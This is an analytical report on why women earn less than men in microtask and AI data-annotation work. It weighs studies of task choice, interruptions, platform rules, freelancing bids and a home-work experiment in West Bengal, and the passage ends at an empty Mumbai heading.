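Suppose five one-hour surveys pay $3, $4, $5, $6 and $7. Joan accepts any survey that pays at least $3, and Peter accepts only those that pay at least $5. If both do every survey they accept, Joan averages $5 an hour and Peter $6, even though they earn the same amount for the same survey.

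Joan has also made $25, and Peter only $18. The two lowest-paid surveys lowered her average, but she earned money from them during two hours in which Peter earned nothing. Her low reservation wage costs her money only if low-paid surveys take up time she could have spent on better-paid ones. A gap in average advertised pay therefore doesn't by itself show that women would have been better off refusing the lowest-paid tasks.

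A lower reservation wage alone would not explain why women in this example completed fewer tasks than men, 206 against 241. If they had done the same tasks as men and some worse-paid ones as well, they would have completed more. Women may have had less time for the platform, or less chance of getting the best surveys.

#### Need and lack of alternatives

Urgent need and a lack of other suitable work can each lower a worker's reservation wage, the lowest pay she will accept. A worker with an electricity bill due tomorrow may take a $3 survey because she cannot risk waiting for a better one. A questionnaire by Adams-Prassl and colleagues suggests that women more often lacked alternatives. Women were 12 percentage points more likely than men to say that an extremely important reason for doing crowdwork was that they could only work from home.

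Need for money does not seem to have driven people to lower-paid tasks. Among both women and men, people with household incomes under $20,000 chose tasks with advertised pay at least 20 cents an hour higher than people with incomes of $100,000 or more did. Workers with postgraduate degrees, who presumably have the best alternatives, chose lower-paid tasks than workers without a degree. People who need the money may put more effort into finding well-paid tasks, while those who don't may pick whatever looks interesting.

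Household income is only a rough measure of need, since a woman in a rich household may have no money of her own. Young workers also tended to choose better-paid tasks and probably had lower incomes, so age may account for part of the pattern. But the gap between women and men was almost the same in the poorest and richest households, so differences in household income cannot explain it.

Litman and colleagues suggest that women who have earned less than men in jobs outside the platform may come to expect less and so settle for less on it. Earlier research with students and in ordinary jobs found that women did expect lower pay. Some economists explain this as a realistic response to discrimination, while others attribute it to women being more pessimistic or men being too optimistic. Litman and colleagues add that describing women's decisions as choices can make inequality seem natural,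 and stress that experiences of unequal treatment may have influenced those decisions.

The same team later tested the idea more directly. According to CloudResearch, they measured what Mechanical Turk workers expected to earn and what they actually earned. They state in their paper's title that "pay expectations explain the gender pay gap in gender-blind workplaces". This is better evidence than a guess based on task choices, but low pay could also be the cause of low expectations. Someone who has found mostly $4 surveys for a year will probably expect about $4 from the next one.

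#### Missing the best surveys, or preferring other ones

Women may also have taken lower-paid surveys because the better-paid ones were already full. Well-paid surveys with 200 places can fill up quickly, and a worker who checks the list twice a day will miss many of them. Litman and colleagues adjusted for how early each worker accepted a task, but this doesn't account for surveys that filled up before she saw them. This explanation would connect task choice with fragmented working time, although the gap among childless workers suggests that childcare is not the main reason for missing good surveys.

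Workers may also accept lower pay for a task they prefer for other reasons. Liang, Hong and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Wage Gap in Online Gig Economy*, asked 276 people on Mechanical Turk to choose between two hourly jobs, one with monitoring and one without. The monitored job paid anywhere from $2 an hour less to $5 an hour more than the other. Women were willing to give up more pay than men to avoid monitoring, and the difference was about 8 percent of hourly pay. Most surveys involve no such monitoring, so the result does not apply to them directly, but it shows that a woman who picks a lower-paid job may be accepting less pay for conditions she prefers rather than undervaluing her work.

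Women did not seem to care less than men about pay in general. When Adams-Prassl and colleagues asked what mattered in choosing tasks, 61 percent of women and 57 percent of men called the reward extremely important, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Do the two Mechanical Turk studies contradict each other?

Adams-Prassl and colleagues found no significant gender difference in task choice and no significant pay gap among childless workers, but Litman and colleagues found a clear gender difference in task choice among both childless workers and parents.

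The studies measured different things about task choice. Adams-Prassl and colleagues compared men's and women's payment per task, but not the advertised hourly pay. A 50-cent task pays $10 an hour if it takes three minutes, but only $2 an hour if it takes fifteen. Payment per task could therefore have been equal even if women had chosen tasks with lower hourly pay.

In the plug-in data, women's tasks paid about 5.5 percent less on average than men's, close to the 5.8 percent gap in advertised hourly pay that Litman and colleagues found. Adams-Prassl and colleagues had only 1,805 workers and could not distinguish this difference from chance, whereas Litman and colleagues had more than 22,000. The similarity may be a coincidence, because payment per task also depends on how long the task takes. But the smaller study does not rule out a gender difference in task choice as large as the one the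 larger study found.

The plug-in may also have made women's and men's choices more alike by showing users what tasks actually paid per hour. Women who would otherwise have accepted low-paid tasks could then avoid them. Comparing the same workers' choices before and after they installed the plug-in would test this.

The results for parents conflict less than they seem to. Litman and colleagues report the gap between childless women and men only in advertised pay. A mother who stops three times during a $6-an-hour survey still has an advertised rate of $6, so this measure cannot show whether interruptions slowed her down. Their findings would contradict the interruption study only if they showed that the gap in actual pay was as large among childless workers as among parents. The plug-in data are also too uncertain to rule out a gap of 5 or 6 percent among childless workers, about what a difference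 in task choice would produce.

#### Surveys and batches

The two studies also covered different kinds of work, mostly surveys in one and almost entirely batch tasks in the other. On the few unit tasks in the plug-in data, women were 0.026 log points behind men, with a p-value of 0.31. This p-value implies a standard error of about 0.025, so the 95 percent range is roughly

−0.026 ± 1.96 × 0.025, or from −0.075 to +0.024 log points

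The result is consistent with women earning between 7 percent less and 2 percent more than men on surveys, so it does not show that there was no gap.

Adams-Prassl and colleagues adjusted for the payment, the type of task and the worker's experience. After similar adjustments, Litman and colleagues found a gap of 32 cents, or about 5.6 percent of $5.70, which lies inside this range. Their full gap of 10.5 percent lies outside it, but is the wrong figure to compare because it does not include these adjustments.

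The match is not exact, because controlling for payment does not remove every effect of task choice. If a woman takes a $1 survey that lasts fifteen minutes and a man takes a $1 survey that lasts ten, the plug-in data would show her earning less per hour even though the payments are the same. The best comparison from the larger study is therefore probably somewhat more than 32 cents, which is closer to the edge of the range, so the two results are compatible, but not by a wide margin.

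Most likely, both studies are right about the work they covered, with women choosing slightly lower-paid surveys and losing time on long batches because they worked in shorter runs. Neither study establishes how much task choice mattered for batches, because Adams-Prassl and colleagues did not compare what a typical worker could earn per hour on the batches that women and men chose. The 32 cents that Litman and colleagues attribute to speed on surveys can have little to do with lost rhythm. Pauses during a survey, or men finding surveys that take less time than stated, are more plausible causes.

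### Two German platforms

In Abendroth's German survey, fathers earned the most on the marketplace for writing and translation, averaging €12.33 an hour, compared with €10.11 for childless men, €8.87 for childless women and €8.52 for mothers. She found no significant gap on the microtask platform, but her sample there included only 19 fathers.

In Abendroth's study, mothers earned about 29 percent less than fathers after adjusting for age and the skill their tasks required. Abendroth reports the gap as 35 percent because she treats 0.346 log points as a percentage. With 31 fathers and 57 mothers in the sample, the true gap could be anywhere from about 6 to 47 percent.

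Her explanation resembles the one based on reservation wages. A person with a good income elsewhere can turn down poor jobs, and clients may also see a strong career as a sign of quality. The background figures fit this explanation. Among fathers, 42 percent had a regular job and 10 percent had no regular work outside crowdwork, compared with 12 and 25 percent of mothers. Of those with other work, fathers earned about €3,600 a month from it and mothers about €950, though a few high earners probably raised the fathers' average.

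Controlling for work and pay elsewhere, however, reduced the pay gap between mothers and fathers only from 0.346 to 0.291 log points. If better alternatives were the main reason for fathers' higher pay, the reduction should have been much larger. Experience explains even less of the gap, because mothers had been on the platform for an average of 64 months and fathers for 66.

Clients also had more control over who did their work on the marketplace than on the microtask platform, where tasks went to whoever accepted first. Marketplace clients could offer jobs only to workers who met certain criteria, or go back to someone who had worked for them before. Well-paid jobs may therefore have reached some workers and not others, whatever their reservation wages.

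### Freelancers who set their own price

Since the two Mechanical Turk studies, research on pay gaps in online work has dealt mostly with freelancing. No later study seems to separate task choice from speed on a microtask platform or in AI data work. Freelancing results are useful for comparison, but pay works differently in that market.

On many freelancing sites, a client posts a project and workers apply with a price. Suppose a woman would accept as little as $20 an hour for a job and a man would accept as little as $30. If the client fixes the pay at $35, as a microtask requester would, both earn $35. If they bid, she may ask for $25 and he for $35, and she will earn $10 an hour less for the same work. With fixed prices, a difference in reservation wages only affects which tasks people take, but with bidding it can also affect what they earn per task.

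Many freelance projects also pay by the hour. A translator who pauses the clock to make lunch still earns the same hourly rate, although a client may not hire her again if she is slow. Losing rhythm after a break therefore cannot lower hourly pay as directly as it does on Mechanical Turk.

Teutloff, Stenzhorn and Kässi (2025), in *Skills, Job Application Strategies, and the Gender Wage Gap*, studied 45,107 hourly-paid projects that freelancers in the United States completed between 2015 and 2021 on a large platform that wished to remain anonymous. Women earned $30.58 an hour on average and men $42.16. For 27,698 of these projects, the researchers also knew which other projects the worker had recently applied for. The table shows how the pay gap in this subset shrank as the researchers compared more similar women and men.

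| Women and men with the same | Gap in log points |
|---|---|
| (no adjustment) | 0.355 |
| education, year and client's country | 0.310 |
| skills as well | 0.140 |
| kind and number of projects applied for as well | 0.094 |
| asking price as well | 0.042 |
| skill level of the projects applied for as well | 0.018 |

The researchers trained a statistical model on the skills that clients requested and the hourly pay of their projects, then used it to estimate what each worker's combination of skills would normally earn. Women more often offered writing or administrative skills, while men more often offered software skills, which pay more. But women also applied for less demanding projects and asked for lower prices than men with equally valuable skills.

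Teutloff and colleagues used a Gelbach decomposition, in which the order of the factors does not matter, and found that asking prices accounted for 52 percent of the explained gap, and skills and education for only about 7 percent. The drop from 0.310 to 0.140 seems to make skills the largest cause because skilled people ask for higher prices. Once the asking price is in the calculation, knowing someone's skills adds little.

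In a bidding market, workers are paid very close to what they ask for, so it isn't surprising that asking prices explain so much. The result shows that the gap is already there when workers apply, but it doesn't explain why women ask for less. The researchers also took asking prices from profiles they collected in 2020 and 2022, after many of the projects had finished. By then, a woman who had repeatedly been hired at $30 might have put $30 on her profile.

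*Why Women Earn Less in the Gig Economy*, a summary from ZEW, the German research institute where Stenzhorn works, states that the study found no evidence of gender discrimination. The article itself is more cautious. Women who expect clients to reject a high bid may ask for less or avoid some projects, and the calculation would count this as application behaviour. The researchers therefore treat their estimate for application behaviour as an upper limit.

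Other studies of freelancing found similar patterns. In Liang and colleagues' study of IT jobs on Freelancer.com in 2013 and 2014, women earned about 81 percent as much per hour as men. They also bid later and preferred jobs with lower budgets. Among 48,019 U.S. workers on the freelancing site Upwork, the median woman's hourly rate was 74 percent of the median man's, according to *Women (Still) Ask For Less*. Revelio Labs' *The Gig Work Gender Gap* (2026) reports that men on Upwork still charge more than women with similar ratings and numbers of projects.

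Asking for less may help women get work. In Teutloff and colleagues' data, women were slightly more likely than men to win the projects they applied for, and their projects lasted longer, averaging 37 hours compared with 29 for men. A few very long projects account for this difference, since the median was about eight hours for both sexes. Women were still more likely to win projects when the researchers compared people with the same skills and asking prices, so low prices cannot be the only reason.

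Teutloff and colleagues suggest that women may depend more on the platform and so prefer steady work, while men with better jobs elsewhere can wait for occasional projects that pay well. They had no data on workers' families or their current income from other work, so they could not test this. If they are right, women charge less partly to avoid weeks without work, and a woman who raised her price might earn more per hour but less over the year.

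## Do platform rules and newer AI training work reward unbroken time?

Some of Mechanical Turk's rules rewarded one long session more than the same minutes spread over a day, while others penalised anyone who worked few hours in total. Newer AI training firms often pay by the hour, which can protect the rate of a worker who has to stop. But their tasks can take hours, and their projects can start or end with almost no warning.

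Under almost any rules, someone who can work for three hours will earn more than someone who can work for twenty minutes, because she works longer. To see what unbroken time adds, suppose that Tom and Nina each have three hours free a day, but Tom's come all at once after dinner, while Nina's come in nine twenty-minute spells between breakfast and bedtime. If a rule leaves Nina worse off than Tom, it rewards unbroken time. Even a rule that treats them alike may penalise Rosa, who has only one twenty-minute spell a day.

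### Being there when good tasks appear

Pay on Mechanical Turk varied so much that catching a good task could matter more than working fast. Lehdonvirta reports in *Flexibility in the Gig Economy* that most tasks in 2012 and 2013 paid perhaps $1 to $2 an hour, and a small fraction perhaps $10 to $20. These "jackpot" tasks appeared only occasionally, and workers soon took them all. He interviewed ten Americans on the site, whom he found through a large forum, so they probably had more contact with other workers than most.

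The plug-in records fit this account. Hara and colleagues found 4,473 requesters who paid more than the US minimum wage on average, but 3,511 of them had fewer than ten tasks each in the data. Some large batches did pay well. Nearly 50,000 video evaluation tasks paid a median of $10.30 an hour, compared with $1.24 for more than 300,000 data transcription tasks.

If a good batch appears at a random moment in a 16-hour day and lasts fifteen minutes, Tom has about a 20 percent chance of being online for some of it, Nina about 33 percent, and Rosa under 4 percent. Nina's chance is higher than Tom's because her visits are spread over more of the day. But Tom is online for more of the batch when he does catch it, so he and Nina average the same number of minutes on it. Short-lived tasks therefore reward frequent visits as much as long ones.

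Platform rules and newer AI training work reward being able to start work immediately even more than having unbroken time. Half of Lehdonvirta's American interviewees used software to help them work, including alarms that went off when a suitable task appeared. One woman said she had cut a shower short to work. A mother feeding a baby may be unable to respond to the same alarm.

*From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) describes a similar race on Remotasks, an annotation platform owned by the data company Scale AI. María, a mother of two in Caracas, starts at 4 a.m. because the tasks may all be gone if she logs on fifteen minutes late. She then keeps checking for new ones all day while looking after her child and her elderly mother. Her log-ins would look like many short sessions, but some of these are caused by a shortage of tasks.

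### Searching and unfinished tasks

A worker who opened Mechanical Turk usually had to find a task before she could earn anything. One of Lehdonvirta's interviewees noticed that she used to search for half an hour at a time. If Tom and Nina each need five minutes to find work at the start of each spell, Tom searches for five minutes a day and Nina for 45. At $3 an hour for the remaining time, he earns $8.75 and she earns $6.75. Their effective hourly pay, which leaves out search time, is $3 for both. The gap in earnings would be smaller if Nina could go back to a batch she already knew, or if Tom's batches kept running out and he had to search again.

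Estimates of search time vary widely. Hara and colleagues counted 4,603 hours between tasks, less than 5 percent of working time, but they included only gaps of up to a minute and so left out longer searches. For *Sometimes It's Like Putting the Track in Front of the Rushing Train* (2024), Lascău, Brumby and colleagues had twelve American workers record their screens for 90 minutes each and found that they spent 17 percent of the time waiting and searching.

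The highest estimate of unpaid time comes from a 2022 study of workers in the Global South, cited in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. The workers averaged 22.7 hours a week on their platform, including 7.8 unpaid hours. That is about 32 unpaid minutes for every paid hour, compared with the 24 minutes women reported in the ILO's 2017 survey.

Unfinished tasks may also have taken up much of workers' time without pay. In the plug-in records, workers returned 12.8 percent of tasks and were not paid for them. Hara and colleagues attribute 45,778 hours to these tasks, nearly a third of all recorded time, and rank them as the largest source of unpaid work.

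The true loss was probably much smaller. Hara and colleagues removed the longest 5 percent of submitted tasks from the data, but apparently kept the longest returned ones. Half of the returned tasks lasted less than half a minute, yet the average was over six minutes, so a few very long ones, perhaps left open in browser tabs, must account for most of the hours. Some returned tasks had probably also been waiting in a queue while the worker did something else. When the researchers merged all overlapping tasks, total recorded time fell by about 45,600 hours, almost as much as they attribute to returned tasks.

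They also write that median hourly pay would rise to $3.18 without unpaid work. But $3.18 is the median across groups of overlapping tasks, while their usual figure of $1.77 is the median across workers, so the difference does not measure what a typical worker lost to unpaid work.

A half-finished task pays nothing, so a task has to fit into the time a worker has. Tom can start a 25-minute survey at almost any point in his evening, but Nina cannot finish it in one sitting, and the time limit may not let her finish it in two. In *Running Out of Time*, Yin, Suri and Gray argue that tight deadlines cause much of the inflexibility in crowdwork. In their experiment, giving workers more control over their time within a task greatly changed how they spread out their work.

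### Approval ratings, tests and rejections

Mechanical Turk's rating system mostly rewarded total hours worked. In Hara and colleagues' data, almost a fifth of tasks required workers to have a minimum number of approved tasks. These paid a median of $4.14 an hour, compared with $2.54 for all tasks. If a requester asks for 1,000 approved tasks and each takes two minutes, a worker needs about 33 hours to qualify. Tom and Nina qualify in just over 11 days, while Rosa needs 100 days.

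Unpaid qualification tasks, such as profile surveys, made up only 0.7 percent of the records. Their effect depends on whether a worker can stop halfway. If a half-hour test must be completed in one sitting, Tom can complete it but Nina cannot, so she cannot do any paid task that requires it.

Hara and colleagues knew the outcome for about 30 percent of tasks, and requesters had rejected only 0.6 percent of these. Workers may have kept the rejection rate low by returning tasks they were unsure about, since a poor approval rate could disqualify them from later work.

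A few rejections hurt workers with short records most. Suppose Rosa does 70 two-minute tasks in her first week and a careless requester rejects four of them. Her approval rate is now 94 percent, so she loses access to every task that requires 95. Tom and Nina each do 630 tasks in the same week, and four rejections would leave each of them above 99 percent.

Long runs also carry a risk, because requesters had up to 30 days to approve or reject work. If Tom spends an evening on 90 tasks for a requester who later rejects them all, he loses three hours' pay and his approval rate for the week drops to 86 percent. Nina would lose less if she worked for several requesters during the day.

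### When the supply of work breaks up the day

Workers who plan long stretches of work do not always get them. Lascău and colleagues analysed the diaries of 18 American crowdworkers, most of them women, who earned on average about 90 percent of their income from online work. The workers first marked when they planned to work during the week, then recorded what they did over 24 hours.

| | Planned | Actual |
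|---|---|---|
| Periods of work | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Average length of a period | 3 h 22 min | 1 h 24 min |
| Total working time | 8 h 17 min | 6 h 13 min |

They started and finished at about the times they had planned, but worked in twice as many separate periods. Of the 6 hours and 13 minutes, they spent 1 hour and 23 minutes waiting or searching without pay.

Lascău and colleagues attribute the broken-up days to the unpredictable supply of tasks. This is plausible, but the averages alone do not prove it. Waiting seems to have counted as working time, so the gaps between working periods were times when people did something else for at least ten minutes. They may have stopped because they could find no good tasks or because a child came home from school. A shortage of work probably explains some of the gaps, and it may also explain some of the breaks in the Mechanical Turk logs that look like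 interruptions at home.

Platform rules can prevent a race for tasks. Lehdonvirta also interviewed ten workers in Nepal and ten in the Philippines. The Nepalese workers used CloudFactory, which set each of them a weekly earnings target, typically 600 rupees (about $6), and a cap, typically 1,500 rupees. The cap stopped a few people from taking all the tasks, so some work was always available. Some workers, especially women with caring duties, could fit the tasks into a fixed daily routine, though power cuts sometimes disrupted it.

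MobileWorks, the platform in the Philippines, assigned tasks to workers, so they did not have to search for them. But when clients ordered too little work, it had nothing to assign. One man, who had left his job to work only for MobileWorks, was online for almost 20 hours a day and slept in front of his computer.

Lehdonvirta concludes that control over working hours depends on how much work is available and how badly the worker needs it. People who live on the work have to be on call when tasks are scarce, while those with other income can wait for a task that comes up when they are free. The interviews support this, although the contrast between platforms partly reflects who used them. Most of the Nepalese workers were students supported by their parents, so they could have kept regular hours on Mechanical Turk too.

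*Crowdworkers' temporal flexibility is being traded for the convenience of requesters* (Lascău, Gould and colleagues, 2022) compared nine platforms open to Americans and identified 19 features that give requesters flexibility by making workers' hours less predictable or limiting their paid time. Workers also raced for tasks on platforms other than Mechanical Turk. The 2024 diary article lists seven platforms, including Clickworker and Microworkers, on which workers had to find and claim tasks themselves.

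### Waiting and sudden closures in newer AI training work

Unpaid waiting is also common among the people who rate search results and chatbot answers for large technology companies. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said they were paid for this time.

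The median worker in the survey earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $435. Three unpaid hours of waiting a week would reduce pay to about $13.60 for each hour at the computer, and eight would reduce it to about $11.80. The union and its partner recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. Most respondents were employees of contractors, and only about a fifth were independent contractors, as microtask workers usually are.

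New workers may have to put in unpaid time before they know whether a project will last. Antonio Casilli, one of the researchers behind the French survey, told AlgorithmWatch that workers mostly train themselves in their own time and at their own expense. Getting accepted can also take a while. Breaking Even This Week, a newsletter that follows workers' online posts, mentions someone who waited four months to join the platform DataAnnotation.

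The article in 凤凰网 describes how quickly the work can then disappear. Katya, an unemployed writer, did an interview with an AI system, signed a contract with Mercor and agreed to a background check and monitoring software. She joined several hundred people writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging other answers. Two days after she started, Mercor paused the project, and a few days later a supervisor announced it was over.

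Sudden closures hit people with few hours the hardest. If a project lasts five days and begins with an hour of unpaid training, Tom and Nina, who work three hours a day, get 14 paid hours. Rosa has 100 minutes in total, so the training leaves her with 40 paid minutes. If the training is a live session, Nina can't do it in pieces either.

Katya's next job offer came on a Sunday evening, with a video briefing due to start 45 minutes after she signed. Because her first job had ended so quickly, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. A parent putting children to bed could easily have missed the briefing. Katya is only one case, but AFP (2025) also reports that most people who refine data for AI can lose their work from one day to the next. One worker told the agency that a former employer still owed her about $900 for three months' work after an update to its payroll software.

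### Who does the newer work

No published source on this newer work seems to report how long women and men, or parents and non-parents, work without a break. The American survey comes closest to describing the workforce. Of those who gave their gender, 52 percent were women and 39 percent men. Workers said they valued being able to take breaks and fit the job around family responsibilities, but this does not show how often they stopped or what they lost by stopping.

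Mushro's survey of 30 Latin American annotators, conducted from May to August 2025, deals directly with women's care duties. The women named low pay and a lack of benefits as their main problems, followed by irregular work and difficulty managing their time. The sample is tiny, respondents helped recruit one another, and Mushro is affiliated with the annotation company Sapien AI. The survey reports that 68.8 percent of respondents were women, which is impossible with 30 answers, so some respondents probably skipped the question.

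Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and people who add AI training to a full-time job. The last group resembles the French men who did microtasks after their main job. But there are no figures on whether men are over-represented in it, or whether women in the same position work in shorter spells.

### Does hourly pay make interruptions cheaper?

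Long tasks, monitoring software and sudden closures are documented. The idea that workers lose more from an interruption in a long task than in a short one is an inference, and nobody seems to have tested it on AI training platforms.

The argument for it starts with simple probability. If interruptions come at random, on average once every 30 minutes, then

chance of finishing a task without an interruption = e^(−minutes ÷ 30)

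The chance of finishing without interruption is about 94 percent for a two-minute image label and 0.25 percent for a three-hour writing task. A worker who leaves an image label unfinished has at most two minutes of work to resume, while one who has spent two hours writing criteria for a good legal answer may have to reread the question, her draft and the instructions.

There is also evidence against it. On Mechanical Turk, breaks lowered hourly pay much less for one-off surveys than for batches, and a long writing task is more like a survey. Such a task may also have natural stopping points, such as the end of a draft. Some platforms let people save unfinished work. Breaking Even This Week mentions workers discovering a "save progress" button, which would let Nina do a one-hour task in three spells.

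The method of payment determines whether workers are paid for the time they spend getting back into a task. Suppose a writing task takes three hours without interruptions, and three interruptions each add ten minutes of rereading. The worker now needs three and a half hours, not counting the breaks.

| Payment rule | Pay for the task | Pay per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| $120 for the task | $120 | $34.29 |
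| $40 for every hour worked | $140 | $40.00 |
| $40 an hour, for at most three hours | $120 | $34.29 |

An uninterrupted worker earns $40 an hour under all three rules. Paying for every hour worked fully protects the interrupted worker's rate, while capping paid hours has the same effect as a fixed price. In the American survey, some employers gave workers an estimated time for each task, and more than half of the workers given estimates felt the times were often too short. An estimate does not necessarily limit pay, but if a contractor refuses to pay for extra time, the hourly rate becomes a piece rate in practice.

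Time tracking can penalize interruptions, depending on what it counts as work. Outsource Accelerator, a trade site, reports that software monitors the billable hours of Mercor's contractors, partly to stop them from using AI to do the work. If the software only stops the clock when a worker leaves, her breaks do not lower her hourly rate. But she again loses pay for the interruption if it also excludes the minutes she spends rereading without typing.

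High rates can make short spells of work worthwhile. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers. At that rate, a lawyer would earn $133 in twenty minutes, if the lawyer can divide the task and the firm pays for part of an hour. A Mechanical Turk worker at $2 an hour would have earned 67 cents in the same time.

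With full hourly pay, the firm bears the cost of the interruptions in the table. It pays $140 for a task that an uninterrupted worker would do for $120. If it gives later projects to the people who finished fastest, the interrupted worker will still earn $40 an hour but get fewer hours.

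## Does microtask work at home widen inequality or reduce it?

Microtask work at home can widen inequality or reduce it, depending on what a woman would otherwise be doing. It pays far less per hour than an ordinary job, and on Mechanical Turk women earned less per hour than men. But in two Indian experiments, about half of the women without paid work took up AI speech-recording jobs when researchers offered them at home. Nobody seems to have followed women in this work over several years, so the long-term effect is unknown.

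### Compared with whom?

Suppose Meera does microtasks for ten hours a week at $3.20 an hour and earns $32. Arjun works the same hours on the same platform at $4 an hour and earns $40. A woman with Meera's education and experience earns $9 an hour in an office, and Meera's sister has no paid work. Meera earns less per hour than Arjun and the office worker, but she earns more than her sister.

Whether the platform has made Meera worse off depends on what she gave up for it. She earns $32 a week more than before if she had no paid work, but $148 a week less if she left a 20-hour-a-week office job at $9 an hour.

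Even if every woman gains, the gap between women and men can grow, because men can use the platform too and may gain more. If Meera and Arjun both earned nothing before, both are better off, but he now earns $8 a week more than she does. On Mechanical Turk, women worked longer than men to earn about as much a month, so the inequality was in free time.

### Similar people in ordinary jobs

Cantarella and Strozzi, in *Workers in the crowd* (2021), compared 2,393 American and European crowdworkers from the ILO surveys of 2015 and 2017 with about 34,000 people in ordinary jobs. They adjusted for age, sex, education, health, household, place of residence and years of experience. They also adjusted for each crowdworker's last job outside the platforms, so that a former office clerk was compared with other clerks.

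After these adjustments, crowdworkers earned 64 percent less per hour than ordinary workers. The gap widened to 70 percent when Cantarella and Strozzi also counted the time ordinary workers spent commuting and the time crowdworkers spent on unpaid activities such as searching for tasks.

The loss was about the same for both sexes. Women in crowdwork lost an estimated 4 percent more than men, but the margin of error runs from 13 percent more to 7 percent less. Women were also not clearly over-represented. In America they made up 48 percent of crowdworkers and 46 percent of ordinary workers, and in Europe 43 percent of crowdworkers and 48 percent of ordinary workers. These shares are approximate, but they give little support to the idea that crowdwork widens the overall pay gap by drawing mainly women into badly paid work.

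Education made almost no difference to crowdworkers' pay. People with degrees earn more in ordinary jobs, so they lose the most by doing microtasks instead. This group includes many of the French women in Tubaro and colleagues' survey.

The 64 percent figure overstates what many crowdworkers gave up, because they might not have found an ordinary job. Cantarella and Strozzi found that people without a job were the most likely to do crowdwork. Someone who labels images in front of the television after a day at the office may be giving up an hour of leisure rather than an hour of paid work at her usual wage.

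Crowdworkers might also be less productive than their qualifications suggest. To check this, the researchers used time spent caring for others as an instrumental variable, assuming that it pushes people into crowdwork but does not otherwise affect their hourly pay. They estimated the loss in hourly pay from crowdwork at 57 percent for all workers and 52 percent for women. But care probably also affects pay by interrupting people while they work. If so, these estimates include some of the loss caused by care, and the true loss from crowdwork is smaller.

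The crowdworkers were more likely than ordinary workers to want more work, but they preferred to find it outside the platform. They were less satisfied with their jobs but reported a somewhat better work-life balance.

### How small disadvantages could add up

People who argue that microtask work widens inequality can point to more than low pay. Each disadvantage may lead to another, so that a woman who starts slightly behind falls further back over time, though researchers have measured only some of these steps.

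| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Women earn less per hour | Measured on Mechanical Turk |
| They need more hours to earn the same money | Follows from the hourly gap, and the Mechanical Turk records agree |
| They have less time to find better tasks or ask for advice | Conjecture by Tubaro and colleagues |
| They qualify later for tasks reserved for experienced workers | The entry requirements are measured, a delay for women is not |
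| The work leads them to a better career less often | Conjecture, based partly on women's fewer contacts in technology jobs |

Figures for Mechanical Turk suggest that the delay in qualifying is small. At the average speeds there, a woman would need 37.5 hours to build up 1,000 approved tasks and a man 32.5. Five extra hours is a real disadvantage, but it occurs only once. Women also did slightly more tasks a month, so at the average rates they would reach 1,000 in 3.7 months and men in 3.9.

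Women had less experience than men on research surveys, so the delay may have been longer for them there. But if disadvantages accumulated, the gap between women and men should have been widest among the most experienced workers. Litman and colleagues found the opposite for advertised pay. The figures therefore provide no evidence of accumulation, though the women who fell furthest behind may have quit, which would hide some of it.

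The argument is more convincing about effects outside the platform. A future employer may give a woman little credit for three years spent labelling images. If she would otherwise have spent those years in an office, the lost experience could cost her far more than the difference in hourly pay, but she may have lost nothing if she would otherwise have had no paid work. To find out which is more common, researchers would need to follow similar women with and without microtask work, which the studies of Mechanical Turk and FouleFactory did not do.

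### An experiment in West Bengal

Researchers who think home-based microtasks reduce inequality focus on women who have no paid work. Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2025), in *Bringing Work Home*, cite an estimate that 166 million women in India would like to work for pay but are out of the labour force. Many families expect a married woman to stay at home, and few Indian jobs can be done from home. The researchers propose changing the jobs without waiting for the expectations to change.

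They tested it between April 2022 and January 2023 with 1,670 households in and around Kolkata. Each included a woman who could read Bangla or Hindi, had access to an Android phone and was neither working nor looking for work. The women were 30 on average, and 69 percent had never worked for pay. Only 36 percent said they had the final say on whether they took a job. The recruiters did not mention work until after the first survey, so the sample was not limited to women who wanted a job.

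The researchers then offered 1,250 of the women, chosen at random, a month of tasks on Karya, an Indian microtask platform. Most tasks involved reading a sentence aloud into the phone, such as a request to set an alarm, to help train speech recognition. Each woman could do up to 1,000 tasks a week for up to one rupee each, so she could earn at most 4,000 rupees (about $50) in the month, roughly a third of an average participating household's monthly income. Even the slowest 5 percent could finish a week's tasks in about twelve hours, so nearly everyone could make about a dollar an hour if her recordings were accurate.

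Chance also decided which of five versions of the job a woman was offered.

| Version of the job | Women who started it |
|---|---|
| In a nearby office, without children | 15% |
| At home, fixed hours, without children beside her | 29% |
| At home, hours of her choice, without children beside her | 29% |
| At home, fixed hours, children allowed | 46% |
| At home, hours of her choice, children allowed | 48% |

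In jobs with fixed hours, a woman picked a three-hour slot, and the app would not open outside it. In jobs that did not allow children, she lost the payment for any recording in which a checker heard a child's voice.

Working at home roughly doubled the share of women who started, and permission to have children nearby raised it by another 16 to 19 percentage points. Free choice of hours made no significant difference, which is surprising because people usually describe it as the main attraction of microtask work. The experiment could have missed an effect of several points, and women with fixed hours still chose their own slot. Even so, most of these women could apparently set aside regular time but needed to spend it at home with their children.

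#### What working at home did to speed

The same experiment is a rare test of whether working at home slows people down. After women had accepted or refused their offers, the researchers randomly chose half of those with a less flexible offer and upgraded them to the most flexible one. As a result, some women who had agreed to work in the office ended up working at home by chance.

Ho and colleagues found that the women at home took about 20 percent longer on each task and were 4 percent less accurate. Their work sessions, defined by the same ten-minute rule as on Mechanical Turk, were about a fifth to a quarter shorter. Women in both places were slower and made more mistakes at the start of a session than later.

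This is stronger evidence for the interruption explanation than the Mechanical Turk records, because workplaces were assigned at random. But it doesn't show whether the same is true of men, and an office differs from a home in other ways, since a supervisor, for example, may keep people at their tasks. The comparison also rests on few women. If about 250 were offered each version of the job, fewer than 40 accepted the office version.

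At a fixed price per task, taking 20 percent longer lowers hourly pay by about 17 percent. Home-based work could still bring in much more money for women as a group. Suppose researchers offer office work to 100 women and home-based work to another 100, and everyone who accepts works 40 hours. The 15 women who accept office work earn 100 rupees an hour, or 60,000 rupees in total. The 48 who accept home-based work earn only 83 rupees an hour, but their total is about 159,000 rupees.

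### Home or office in Mumbai

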